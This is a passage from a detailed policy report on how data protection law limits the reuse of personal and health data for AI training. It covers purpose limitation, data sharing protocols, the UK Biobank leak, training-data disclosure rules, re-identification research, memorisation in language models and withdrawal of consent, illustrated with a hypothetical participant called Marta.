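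The premise is largely true, and the objection would be strong if CNIL required a complete list of uses, but CNIL asks only for foreseeable capabilities. A company that plans to sell an assistant must have some idea of what the assistant will be able to do. The objection is still partly valid for abilities that surprise the developer. CNIL suggests that developers can describe a system's limits more exactly after testing it, but by then they have already trained the model on people's data.

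More seriously, the recommended remedy would weaken the limit that a purpose is supposed to place on which data a controller may use. If the purpose is general ability, almost any record could help, including a recording of Marta's brain activity. *GDPR & AI* also urges regulators not to make assumptions about which data a model needs. If regulators accepted both requests, a developer could justify nearly any data it wanted, and any real limit would have to come from the unspecified safeguards.

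### One sleep recording, three new uses

To see how the five factors apply, suppose that the maker of Marta's headband collected her recordings only to send her a report each morning of how long she spent in each stage of sleep. Suppose also that its legal basis was its contract with her rather than her consent, so that the stricter view about consent does not settle the matter at once. The company now considers three new uses.

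It could train a sleep-staging model to label each part of the night more accurately in its customers' reports. It could train a general health model to estimate a person's risk of depression, heart disease and other illnesses from one night's signals, and sell that model to clinics. Or it could give the recordings to another company that is training a general-purpose assistant on text, images and sensor data.

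| Factor | Sleep-staging model | General health model | General-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Link between purposes | Close, because the report depends on sleep staging | Partial, because both concern health but the report needs no predictions of illness | Very weak, because most of the assistant's work has nothing to do with sleep |
| (b) Context and expectations | Customers may expect the maker to improve its reports | Marta asked for a sleep report and had no reason to expect medical screening | Marta has no relationship with the assistant's developer |
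| (c) Nature of the data | Health data | Health data, which the maker now searches for signs of illness | Health data, which the developer mixes with many other kinds |
| (d) Consequences for Marta | Probably slight | Serious if anyone applies the model to her | Hard to estimate, because the uses are open |
| (e) Safeguards | The maker can replace names with codes and keep the recordings on its own servers | The maker can do the same, but clinics will hold the model | The maker loses control of the recordings when it hands them over |

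The sleep-staging model would probably pass. Factor (c) counts against it, as it does against every use of these recordings, so the maker would need good safeguards and should tell its customers what it is doing. But the new purpose serves the old one, and Marta may get a better report.

The general health model is a harder case. The company could argue that sleep is part of health and that clinics would use the model to help patients. But it could also run the finished model on the recordings it already has, including those of Marta, a nurse who works nights. An estimate that she is depressed could do her serious harm if it reached her employer or an insurer. Promising never to apply the model to its customers would reduce that risk and improve the company's position on factors (d) and (e). It would not change what Marta expected when she bought a headband, and a regulator would probably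 still find the purposes incompatible.

The assistant would almost certainly fail because the link is remote, Marta could not have expected the transfer, and a company that cannot say what the consequences will be cannot show that they are acceptable. This use is hypothetical, as far as anyone outside the companies knows.

Even for the sleep-staging model, the maker would still need an Article 9 exception, which for a commercial product will often mean Marta's explicit consent. So many makers of wearables will have to ask their customers for consent anyway.

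A company might try to avoid the test by naming all three uses in its terms from the start. The EDPB accepts that a controller can collect data for several purposes at once, so there would be no later purpose to compare with an earlier one. But each purpose would still have to be specific and have a legal basis. The EDPB also says that a controller may not make a service conditional on consent to research it does not need. By the same reasoning, Marta should be able to refuse the use of her data for the assistant and still get her sleep report.

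The result for the health model would change if the company developed it as research, working with a university, passing an ethical review and publishing its methods and findings. The presumption would then apply, and Marta's expectations would no longer matter under Article 5(1)(b), although she would be no more likely to expect this use than the commercial one. The difference in treatment is defensible because published research adds to knowledge that everyone can use and ethical review gives her some protection. It is harder to defend if an insurer can obtain the finished model, because an insurer seeking to use the original recordings would have had little chance of passing the compatibility test.

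### Limits that follow the model

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, first circulated in 2024, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to prevent this kind of transfer. In their example, psychiatric patients at a university hospital volunteer voice recordings and their medical records for research on diagnosis. The researchers train a model that predicts depression or anxiety disorders from speech. An insurance company then obtains the model and applies it to people who call its hotline.

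The GDPR may not prevent this, because it covers only personal data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier assume that the hospital has made both the training data and the model anonymous. Voices are hard to anonymise, and regulators decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. If the assumption holds, the purpose for which the patients gave their data no longer binds anyone after anonymisation. The hospital can give the insurer either the model or the dataset to train its own. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier consider the second route a realistic danger because UK Biobank, a large collection of health data for research, shared anonymised datasets with insurance companies.

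The GDPR applies again when the insurer analyses a caller's voice, since the prediction is personal data about the caller. But the caller is a different data subject, so the purpose the patients agreed to does not protect the caller. The insurer can ask for the caller's consent, but a caller who refuses may not get insurance.

Under the EDPB's opinion, this gap exists even when a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully. If the developer then anonymises the model, and operating it involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to that operation. If someone later uses the model to process new personal data, the earlier breach should not make the new processing unlawful. Regulators can still act against the developer over the original training.

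Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules to close the gap. The first is that people may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. The second is that anyone who trains a model on a dataset, even an anonymous one, must be able to prove why the data was originally collected, and both the training and the later use must keep to that purpose. Under these rules, the insurer could not use the hospital's model or its recordings to score applicants.

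Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier offer two main reasons. First, patients who volunteer for medical research trust the hospital to use their recordings for medicine, and an insurer profiting from those recordings betrays that trust just as much if they are anonymised. Second, a developer can use recordings of a few hundred patients to build a model that estimates the mental health of almost anyone whose voice the developer can record. The GDPR's purpose rule was designed to give each patient control over their own data, so it does little for someone outside the dataset who phones an insurer. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier consider merely possessing such a model a form of power over other people, which public authorities should control before anyone uses the model.

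The same concern exposes a weakness in the five-factor test. Under factor (d), the headband maker must consider the consequences for people like Marta, whose recordings it wants to reuse. The general health model might do much more harm to people who never owned a headband, but the test doesn't clearly cover their interests.

Under the proposal, anyone who trains or reuses a model would check that the data's original purpose fits the new one and assess what other people might do with the model, including unintended uses. If the assessment revealed a high-risk use, the developer would have to register the model in a public database. To publish such a model for anyone to download, the developer would first need a regulator's permission. The regulator could instead require hosted access, where the model stays on the developer's servers and approved users send queries to it.

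### Can anyone enforce a limit on a model?

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the existing purpose rule "rather toothless". Controllers judge for themselves whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose, using criteria the two scholars find insubstantial, and after several rounds of reuse nobody can trace where the data came from. A sceptic can fairly ask why a second purpose rule would work better than the one regulators already struggle to enforce.

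The proposal shifts the burden of proof to developers. They would have to document a dataset's original purpose before training on it, so a regulator would not have to trace its history. This would make enforcement much easier, but many old datasets circulate without good records, and researchers would no longer be able to use even the harmless ones.

Proof of origin would not reveal how a company uses a model in private. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier acknowledge that the insurer could build the psychiatric model into a larger system for assessing risk, so that no diagnosis appears in the output or in a customer's file. A regulator could learn from a public register that the model exists, but only an inspection would show that the insurer uses it. Registration would also depend on the developer's own assessment of the risks of reuse, which the developer could understate. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier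 criticise the EU's AI Act for a similar weakness, since providers could misstate a system's purpose to avoid the strictest rules.

Hosted access is the most convincing part of the plan. A hospital that kept the voice model on its own servers could refuse the insurer an account and log everyone else's queries. But this works only for models that nobody has yet released, because the developer cannot recall copies of the weights once people have downloaded them.

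General-purpose models raise a different difficulty. The hospital's recordings have one source and one purpose, whereas an assistant's training corpus may combine Marta's forum thread with newspaper articles, computer code and millions of other people's chats. If a model may serve only the purposes for which all of these data were collected, it may have no permitted use. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier sometimes use a looser standard, under which the new purpose need only be compatible with the old. Developers would then face much the same vague test that the proposal was meant to improve on. The proposal therefore suits the headband, the phone study and the hospital much better than an assistant pretrained on the web.

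### Research without a fixed destination

The other strong objection concerns research. Scientists often search large datasets for patterns nobody predicted, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier acknowledge that most scholars who have studied the question consider purpose limitation incompatible with this practice. They reply that their rule is aimed at the finished model and its later uses, so researchers could explore freely. They would exempt research projects from the AI Act's duties and register a model's purpose only after training. They also expect more people to volunteer their data if they know insurers cannot obtain the results.

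Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's last point is plausible, though they offer no measurements to support it. The rest of their reply is less convincing, because their rule for models restricts training as well as use. Researchers who discovered that the voice model could also detect early Parkinson's disease could not develop it for that use if the patients had volunteered only for research on psychiatric diagnosis, but they could if the stated purpose was "medical care", which Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give as an example.

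A purpose that broad seems a reasonable compromise for medical data. It would let doctors follow an unexpected finding and still exclude the insurer. But patients would know less about what they were joining, and some who would gladly help psychiatrists might not want to contribute to every other branch of medicine.

Legislators could ban particular uses rather than restrict models, for instance by forbidding insurers to infer psychiatric illness from a caller's voice. Such a ban would not interfere with research, and it would protect callers whatever data the model was trained on. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would answer that violations of individual rights are hard to prove and seldom reach a court, so it is safer to prevent the insurer from getting the model. A ban on one use would also not protect the patients if the hospital sold the model to an employer or an advertiser. Because the two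 approaches protect different people, a legislature that cared about both callers and patients would have reason to adopt both.

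## Disclosing where data came from and who may reuse them

A stated purpose limits reuse only if the people who later hold the data know the purpose. Researchers who share data therefore set out the limits in a sharing protocol, which covers who may receive the data, what recipients may do with them, whether they may pass them on, how long they may keep them and what agreement they must sign. For Marta's phone study, a protocol might have allowed only university researchers studying mental health to receive the logs and required them to delete their copies after five years. If the university had disclosed this before the study began, she could have considered it when deciding whether to join.

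The person who signs the agreement personally promises to respect these limits. PhysioNet, an archive of hospital records and recordings of body signals, requires recipients of its more sensitive datasets to promise not to try to identify anyone or share their access. They must also take reasonable care over security and report anything that might identify a person. PhysioNet uses similar terms for a set of sleep recordings from wearables much like Marta's. Under the licence for PhysioNet's hospital records, these obligations continue even after one side ends the agreement.

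### Open download and controlled access

Most of the archive needs no such agreement. According to PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?*, anyone can download the open datasets without logging in, provided they follow the licence. For the hospital records, staff first check who an applicant is and whether they have a legitimate interest in the data, which usually takes one to two weeks. The applicant also completes a training course and signs the agreement. Every member of a team must do this separately, and a lecturer may not share the data with a class.

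Open download lets a student without a university affiliation check a published result. But if Marta's university released her logs for open download, it would have no list of who downloaded them. If someone later found a way to identify the participants, the university could not ask the downloaders to delete their copies. Controlled access provides that list, but it takes staff time and turns away some people who would have done no harm.

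Recipients of data also depend on its documentation. *Open Data Sets in Human Activity Recognition Research* (2023) examines the datasets that researchers use to build software that recognises activities such as walking from sensor signals. Drawing on a literature review and a questionnaire sent to selected researchers, it identifies problems in how people construct, share and search for these datasets. It recommends more attention to descriptions, metadata, recording conditions, anonymity and the upkeep of the platforms that host the data.

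Such gaps can make a dataset useless or misleading. If a description leaves out whether participants wore the sensor on the wrist or the hip, another team may train a model that fails on the team's own recordings, because the same step produces a different signal in each place. If it leaves out the terms of consent, the team cannot tell whether participants agreed to anything like its project. If a platform closes, copies of the data may remain after the page stating their terms is gone. The review relied on a questionnaire to selected researchers, so it can identify problems that experts recognise but not how many datasets have them. Trained models often lack documentation too. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, the page where developers describe a model.

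### How a dataset loses its conditions

Even a well-documented dataset can lose its conditions when someone copies it. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank, which has about half a million participants, that someone was offering participants' records for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. The oversight committee of UK Biobank (2026) investigated three listings and traced the first to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital in China:

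1. UK Biobank approved the hospital's project under its Material Transfer Agreement, which sets the terms on which researchers may use the data.
2. A postgraduate whom the hospital had not registered on the project used a registered colleague's login.
3. The postgraduate exported records of individual participants, which UK Biobank believes they had altered first. Policy and technical controls restricted such downloads, but researchers could still take away their results, and nobody screened these files for participants' records.
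4. The postgraduate offered the records on Xianyu. A buyer would have received a table of data without signing any agreement with UK Biobank.

The records did not include names, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought them, though its committee acknowledges that it had little opportunity to verify this independently. The case therefore involves no known merging or relicensing, but a buyer could easily have combined the table with other health datasets and uploaded the result under a licence that permits any use. The buyer would have had no right to grant that licence, but a developer who downloaded the merged file would have seen only the new licence and had little reason to look for an older one.

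Conditions on reuse can also be lost by accident. UK Biobank says researchers have unintentionally put participants' data in public code repositories. It now scans for such data every day and has suspended a major American university because one of its researchers was careless. A copy can keep its conditions. One dataset on Hugging Face requires the same training certificate as PhysioNet, but only because the uploader chose to repeat the requirement.

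Older copies are harder to control. Until 2024, many researchers downloaded UK Biobank's data to their own computers and promised to delete them afterwards. In a debate transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026), one speaker recalled using exercise tests from about 100,000 participants to develop software that detects an irregular heartbeat. The team deleted the data when its paper came out in 2020. But Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* reports that a significant number of research groups still hold such data. The oversight committee wants UK Biobank to get these copies deleted and to audit the results, which the agreement already allows.

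Critics had complained before the listings appeared that practice fell short of the rules. *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, argued that safeguards "promised in theory are undermined in practice". UK Biobank has since moved towards preventing copies instead of relying on promises. It closed its platform in April and, in *UKB-RAP*, announced a gradual reopening from September, at first without downloads. Staff would then check a limited number of files by hand, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. UK Biobank will also examine researchers' and institutions' identity, qualifications and ability to manage data, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026).

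### What repositories allow AI developers to do

A trained model can also carry information out of a repository, and repositories disagree about how to treat it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which controls access to large collections of genetic data, states its position in *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025). UK Biobank sets out its rules in *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) deals mainly with researchers who send hospital records to chatbots. The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC), which runs a secure computing environment for researchers, has the strictest rule on taking models out.

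| Repository | May researchers train a model? | May they share the trained model? | May they give the data to a public AI service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, controlled human genomic data | Yes, if NIH has approved the use | A generative model only with collaborators who also have approval | No |
| UK Biobank | Yes | Yes, unless the model could reproduce participants' records or serve as a substitute for them | No |
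| PhysioNet, credentialed data | They may use language models on their own computers | The notice does not cover this | Only if the service keeps no data, does not train on them and lets no human review them |
| UK LLC | Yes, inside its secure environment | No, because no model may leave | They may not take a model in or out |

NIH treats a generative model, including its parameters, as a derivative of the data. Researchers therefore cannot keep the model after their project closes, although they can apply to extend the project. NIH describes these restrictions as a temporary pause and has asked the public how it could allow sharing safely. A separate proposal (NIH, 2025) would set common requirements for deciding which data about research participants need controlled access.

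Under NIH's approach, as in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal, limits on the data also apply to models trained on it. UK Biobank's approach protects participants' confidentiality but does little to limit what the models are used for. Suppose researchers used its data to train a model that estimates a person's risk of depression from their movements, and the model could not reproduce anyone's record. UK Biobank would let them offer the model to third parties on any reasonable terms they chose, so an insurer might obtain it. The researchers must return the model's parameters to UK Biobank so that others can use them too. The researchers themselves judge whether the model could reveal participants' data.

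NIH's notice might not stop the insurer either. It covers generative models, and a model that produces only a risk score is not generative. Both institutions are more concerned that a model could disclose the data than that someone could use it against people outside the dataset.

### What AI developers must disclose

Developers must use the official template for the EU's public summary of training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission can fine a company that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AI Accountability Lab reports that the Commission's AI Office is already investigating compliance.

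Even a fully completed template would leave out much of what Marta might want to know. A company must name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets used for that type of content. If a company took 5 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, the threshold would be 150 billion tokens. The phone logs of a thousand students, at a million tokens each, would come to 1 billion, so the company could describe the data from Marta's study in general terms without naming the dataset.

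If a company obtained Marta's headband recordings privately, it would have to name the dataset only if the public already knew about it. For web pages, large companies must list the 10% of domains from which they took the most content. This list might reveal that a company had copied from her forum, but not whether it had used her thread. The Commission says the summary does not replace the information companies separately owe people under data protection law.

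OpenAI lists kinds of sites rather than domain names, among them "community and general-interest sites", which could include Marta's forum. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) also lists kinds of sites and adds that they include addresses ending in .com, .org and .net. OpenAI ticked "No" when asked whether it had trained GPT-6 Astra on users' interactions with the model, but ticked "Yes" for interactions with its other products and named ChatGPT. Someone who read only the first answer might wrongly conclude that the company does not train on chats.

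Blankvoort and colleagues built a scoring system with 242 measures to assess such summaries. It separates transparency, which includes whether the information is complete and correct, from usefulness, which depends on whether people can find and understand it. In AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5*, an evaluation of an earlier OpenAI summary, the section on user data scored 74 out of 100 for transparency but 50 for usefulness. AI Accountability Lab reports that the researchers had trouble finding the summaries and came across some only by accident, after a long search.

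California has its own disclosure law, AB 2013. It applies to anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, even for free, according to the legal research institute LawAI. The few exemptions cover systems for security, aviation and national defence, according to *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) by the law firm Goodwin. Goodwin warns that businesses that substantially modify another company's model may also have to comply. Developers must describe their datasets' sources, owners and size, among other things, but the law accepts estimates and general descriptions, according to the business news site PYMNTS.

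OpenAI met this duty with a few paragraphs that do not name a single dataset. There it says its data collection began in about 2018, but its EU summary gives March 2013 as the start of its crawling. The earlier date may refer to the age of the pages, but neither document explains the difference. Anthropic's disclosure acknowledges that data from the internet may incidentally include personal information. Tyler Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, infers from the disclosure's style that a chatbot wrote it and that companies are not taking the law seriously. The lack of detail is a stronger complaint, because style is weak evidence of authorship and a human could have written something equally uninformative.

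### Does disclosure transfer more easily than consent?

Disclosure is more practical than consent for data that companies have already collected. A company can publish one document for everyone, including people it cannot contact, and it can do so after training a model. It must reach each person to ask for consent. Even UK Biobank, whose participants all volunteered, took too long to tell them about the sale listings, and its oversight committee recommended obtaining contact details for every participant.

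The EU summary and AB 2013 require companies to describe where data came from, but they don't limit who may use the data next, as a research sharing protocol does. An AI developer usually keeps its training data and sells access to the model or releases its weights, so the equivalent of a protocol's list of permitted recipients would be a statement of who may use the model and for what. Companies don't have to include one in either disclosure. Disclosure also doesn't give Marta a way to refuse. It can help her use whatever rights she has, but only if it is specific enough to show that they apply to her.

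Companies object that the choice of training data is a trade secret. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued to block California's AB 2013. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that in March a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general because the company had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'. A better-documented claim might still succeed. xAI appealed, and CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, expected an opinion before the end of 2026, according to its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

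The objection has some force, since a rival that knew a company's sources and their exact proportions could copy years of work cheaply. But Marta does not need to know the proportions. A company could tell her privately whether it had used a particular page. The Commission already recommends that companies voluntarily answer requests about specific domains, mainly to help copyright holders. A competitor could try to reconstruct the list by sending thousands of requests, but the company could limit how many it answers. AI Accountability Lab gave NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models a B for transparency and GPT-6 Astra a C+, so at least one large company has managed to disclose more. NVIDIA may have less to lose from disclosure because it mainly sells chips.

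Scale is a weaker objection to most of these improvements. A company would need only one line to state which version of Common Crawl it used. A computer could search a list of every page in a corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens, even though nobody could read it all, and the template already suggests publishing the domain names as a downloadable file.

Finding everything about one person is harder. Other sites may have quoted Marta's post without her username, and a company that made its corpus searchable by name would let anyone look up other people. Searching by web address would avoid much of that danger, because Marta knows the address of her thread and a stranger who had it would learn little more from the search. Her phone logs have no web address, and the university removed her name from them, so she would need the name of the dataset to find out whether a company used them. The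 company could publish that name without revealing how much of the data it used.

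## Whether people stay identifiable, and whether they can withdraw

When Marta's university removed the names from its phone logs, it may also have ended most of the duties anyone owed her over that data. The Common Rule stops applying once researchers can no longer readily ascertain whose information they hold, and the GDPR does not cover anonymous data. Many other laws work similarly. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) noted in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* that privacy legislation in most jurisdictions lets organisations disclose de-identified health data for secondary uses without patients' consent.

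The reasoning is that these duties protect people from what others might learn about them or do to them. If nobody can connect a record with Marta, she cannot lose a job over it, and nobody could find her to ask for consent anyway. Under this threshold, researchers also don't have to trace thousands of former students before sharing useful data. But the threshold does not help a psychiatric patient who simply does not want an insurer to profit from her voice, and it makes nearly all of Marta's protection depend on whether someone could still pick her out.

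### Anonymous, pseudonymous and de-identified data

People often use these three terms interchangeably, but they have different legal consequences.

| Term | What it means | Does the GDPR apply? | In Marta's phone study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous | A code replaces the name, and separate information links the code to the person | Yes, for anyone who could reasonably make the link | The university keeps a list of which code belongs to which student |
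| De-identified | Someone has removed names and other identifiers, but a person may still be recognisable | Only if someone could still reasonably identify a person | The logs have no names but show each student's movements |
| Anonymous | The chance of identifying anyone is insignificant | No | The university publishes only the average number of daily calls for a thousand students |

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, define identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. Under this definition, an advertising company that recognises the same browser on several websites has identified the person using it, even if the company never learns their name.

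Whether data are personal can also depend on who holds them. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends an independent research institute extracts from patient records that do not identify the patients by themselves. Whether the extracts are personal data for the institute depends on what the institute could find out, not on what the hospital knows. But if the institute is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who could identify the patients, they become personal data for the institute too. A university that put Marta's logs online would therefore have to consider what her friends, colleagues and neighbours know about her.

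A dataset is anonymous only if the chance of identifying each person in it is insignificant, so one student with an unusual routine can bring the whole file under the GDPR. If a new technique later makes identification likely, the data become personal again, and whoever holds the data is responsible for how they use it. The EDPB gives limited weight to contracts in which recipients promise not to identify anyone, like the one PhysioNet uses, because the parties can revise or ignore them.

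### What movement, heart and brain signals give away

Location records are the clearest case. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues examined fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records showed only the nearest antenna, hour by hour, yet four places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. To find Marta in such a dataset, someone would need to know where she was on four occasions, which is hard for a stranger but easy for a colleague who knows her shifts. According to *Ethics of Wearable-Based Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Detection*, Fuller and colleagues consider it impossible to fully anonymise location and activity data. Their map of one week of the lead author's travel shows where he lives and works.

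Movement data without location is much less revealing on its own. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (Na, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used recordings from 14,451 Americans who had worn a movement sensor on the hip for a week. The researchers added up the movement in each 20-minute block and trained a program on the totals from Monday to Wednesday. Using the Thursday and Friday totals and six demographic facts (age, sex, education, income, ethnicity and country of birth), the program matched about 95% of adults and 86% of children to the right record.

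That result is less alarming than it sounds, because the demographic facts alone matched about 81% of adults and movement alone matched only about 6%. Still, in the 2003–2004 group of 4,720 adults, movement alone found about 280, whereas guessing would have found about one, so even coarse movement data contain some identifying information. The conditions also favoured the program, because in the main analysis everyone it looked for was in both sets of data, wearing the same model of sensor in the same week. An employer with a fitness tracker recording from another year would probably do worse.

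Studies of other body signals report high accuracy too. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy*, a review that covers heart rate, pulse and gait, finds that small fragments of de-identified wearable data can be enough for a match. In 2015, Emily Finn and colleagues at Yale compared brain scans of 126 people taken on two different days. They matched about 93% of people when everyone rested during both scans, but as few as 54% when people did something different in each. They used a hospital-type scanner, which records far more detail than a headband.

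Accuracy in a group of 126 is a poor guide to accuracy in a whole population. Suppose a program wrongly matches recordings from two different people once in a thousand comparisons. If it looks for Marta among 100 volunteers, it will usually make no false matches. Among a million headband owners, it will make about a thousand, and her own recording will be mixed in with them. But someone who also knew her sex, year of birth and city could discard nearly all the false matches. The matches Na and colleagues made also depended mostly on demographic facts.

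A match also requires a second recording of the same person, and developers may now be creating collections that contain one. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers combine clinical recordings, some decades old, with data from commercial devices. If Marta once had an EEG in hospital, such a collection could include both that recording and the ones from her headband at night.

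### How much personal text models retain

A model can memorise some of its training data and expose people even after the developer has deleted the dataset. It can also expose them through membership inference, which means working out whether a person's data were in the training set, without necessarily recovering them. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on data from psychiatric patients, anyone who learned that Marta's data were in the training set would know that she had been a psychiatric patient.

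Recent measurements of how much language models memorise disagree. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested whether Pythia, a family of open language models, would reproduce 483 email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses from its training data. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest 2.7%. The largest model reproduced nearly 20% of the email addresses but fewer than 5% of the phone numbers.

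Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) doubt that such results show memorisation. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, they tested three older multilingual models in 32 languages. The largest model reproduced about 1% of email addresses and 0.2% of phone numbers, and in nearly all of these cases the surrounding text already contained most of the answer. An email address often consists of its owner's name, and an office's phone number may differ from its fax number by one digit. When the researchers excluded such cases, the rate fell to almost zero.

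Subramani and colleagues did not exclude them, so part of their 13.6% may be good guessing. We don't know how much, because the two teams tested different models on different data. The distinction also matters legally. The EDPB suggests testing whether an inference really depends on someone's data by comparing what one can infer with and without that person's record. A model that could guess Marta's work email from her name and her hospital could do so without her record, but one that could repeat her account of her insomnia would probably have learned it from her thread.

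Neither team looked for personal stories of that kind. Both used older models with public training data, since most developers of newer models do not publish theirs. Subramani and colleagues found that larger models reproduced more, but that trend alone is not enough to estimate a rate for today's frontier systems, because their developers may filter personal details or remove repeated text.

Membership inference has so far worked poorly on language models. Researchers often score a method by the probability that it ranks a random training example above a random example the model never saw, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) tested one of the strongest known methods on models of up to a billion parameters. The method scored between 0.5 and 0.7 in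 practical settings. Luo and colleagues found that eight methods performed close to chance. In *CheckMIABench* (2026), one method did 2.5 times better than guessing on a very small model, but its advantage shrank on larger ones.

These averages are reassuring for most people, but a few could still be badly exposed, often those whose records are unusual. A test that finds no leak may also simply be too weak to detect one, as Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) stress in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*. A test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would on average flag one of every 1,000 training records even if the model had retained nothing. Two or three more flags would hardly stand out, so the test could miss several people whose data the model had retained. Brännvall and colleagues want developers to validate such tests as laboratories validate theirs, on cases where the right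 answer is known, and to report the smallest leak each test can detect.

### When a model counts as anonymous

In its Opinion 28/2024 the EDPB set two conditions for treating a model as anonymous when a developer has trained it on personal data:

- the likelihood of extracting those people's personal data directly from the model is insignificant;
- the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, is also insignificant.

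Both conditions must hold for every person whose data the developer used, taking into account all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators decide case by case, and a developer cannot simply assert that its model is anonymous. Regulators may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use. Some models fail these conditions by design, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

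Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had taken a different position five months earlier. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) concludes that language models store no personal data. The paper gives the example of the name Mia Müller, which a model processes as the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model learns how often fragments follow one another, and in the authority's view these numbers describe language rather than any particular Mia Müller. The authority adds that extracting training data takes expertise and usually access to the original dataset, to check that the model didn't invent the text. It therefore doubts that extraction is a means anyone is reasonably likely to use.

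The argument from fragments is weak. A compressed photograph contains no visible piece of a face either, yet software can restore the face. In reply to a similar comparison with encryption, Hamburg says that no key can restore all of a model's training data. That is true, but it does not help a person whose details can be extracted. The argument from effort is better. It could show that a particular model is anonymous because extracting personal data from it is difficult, but it cannot show this for language models in general. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make identification techniques quicker and cheaper.

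Germany's authorities disagree with each other. The federal data protection commissioner (BfDI, 2025) states that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) points out that data protection law does not directly settle how to classify information in a model's parameters, although the GDPR's definition of personal data can cover it if someone can extract it from the model.

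The disagreement affects what Marta can ask for. In Hamburg's view, she has rights over the chats she typed and an assistant's answers about her, but not over the model. In the EDPB's view, the GDPR can also apply to the model if it retains her data.

### Withdrawing before training

Withdrawal is simplest while researchers are still collecting data. Marta could have switched off the logging app at any time without penalty. However, the US Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees compliance with the Common Rule, advises that researchers may keep and analyse data they gathered before someone withdrew, as long as the analysis is part of the approved study. This makes sense in a drug trial, because if patients who feel worse are more likely to leave, deleting their records would make the drug look safer than it is. The reason is weaker for a large training corpus, where one student's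 logs would seldom change the result.

The GDPR puts more of the burden on whoever wants to keep the data. If Marta withdraws her consent, the headband maker must erase her recordings on request unless it has another legal basis for keeping them. If a company relies on legitimate interest, she can object on grounds relating to her situation, and the company must stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override hers. However, withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, and researchers can refuse to erase data if doing so would make their research impossible or seriously impair it. A European university might therefore also keep Marta's old logs, but it would have to show why it needed them.

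De-identification can defeat these rights in practice. If the university destroyed the list linking codes to students, it could no longer tell which logs were Marta's, and the GDPR excuses a controller from most requests to exercise these rights when it cannot identify the person. To have her data removed, Marta would have to show that she was still identifiable by giving details that matched her record, such as her old address and the hours she worked. That would contradict any promise of anonymity the university had made to her.

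Sharing data makes withdrawal even harder. A controller that erases someone's data must inform the recipients, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. When data can be downloaded openly, nobody knows who all the recipients are, and a developer that has merged a copy with other archives may not know which recordings to remove. The date in the constructed consent clause for the walking study therefore mattered, because it told participants how long withdrawal would be fully effective.

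The EDPB similarly suggests that AI developers who rely on legitimate interest could leave a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and training on it, and let people opt out during that time without giving a reason. This would help Marta more than most remedies available later, provided someone told her that the period had begun.

### Withdrawing after training

After training, a developer can delete Marta's data from its servers and still have a model that the data helped to shape. The surest way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without her data. This may be affordable for a small sleep model, but for a large language model it is too expensive to expect of a company each time a user withdraws. A developer who plans ahead can divide the training data into parts and train a separate component on each, so that a withdrawal requires retraining only one component.

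Machine unlearning means removing the influence of a person's data from a trained model. Exact unlearning requires retraining the model at least in part. Approximate methods adjust the finished model so that it behaves more as if it had never seen the data. They require less computation, but Brännvall and colleagues point out that it is hard to verify whether they have worked, because this requires another test with its own limits. Removing some records can also leave other people more exposed.

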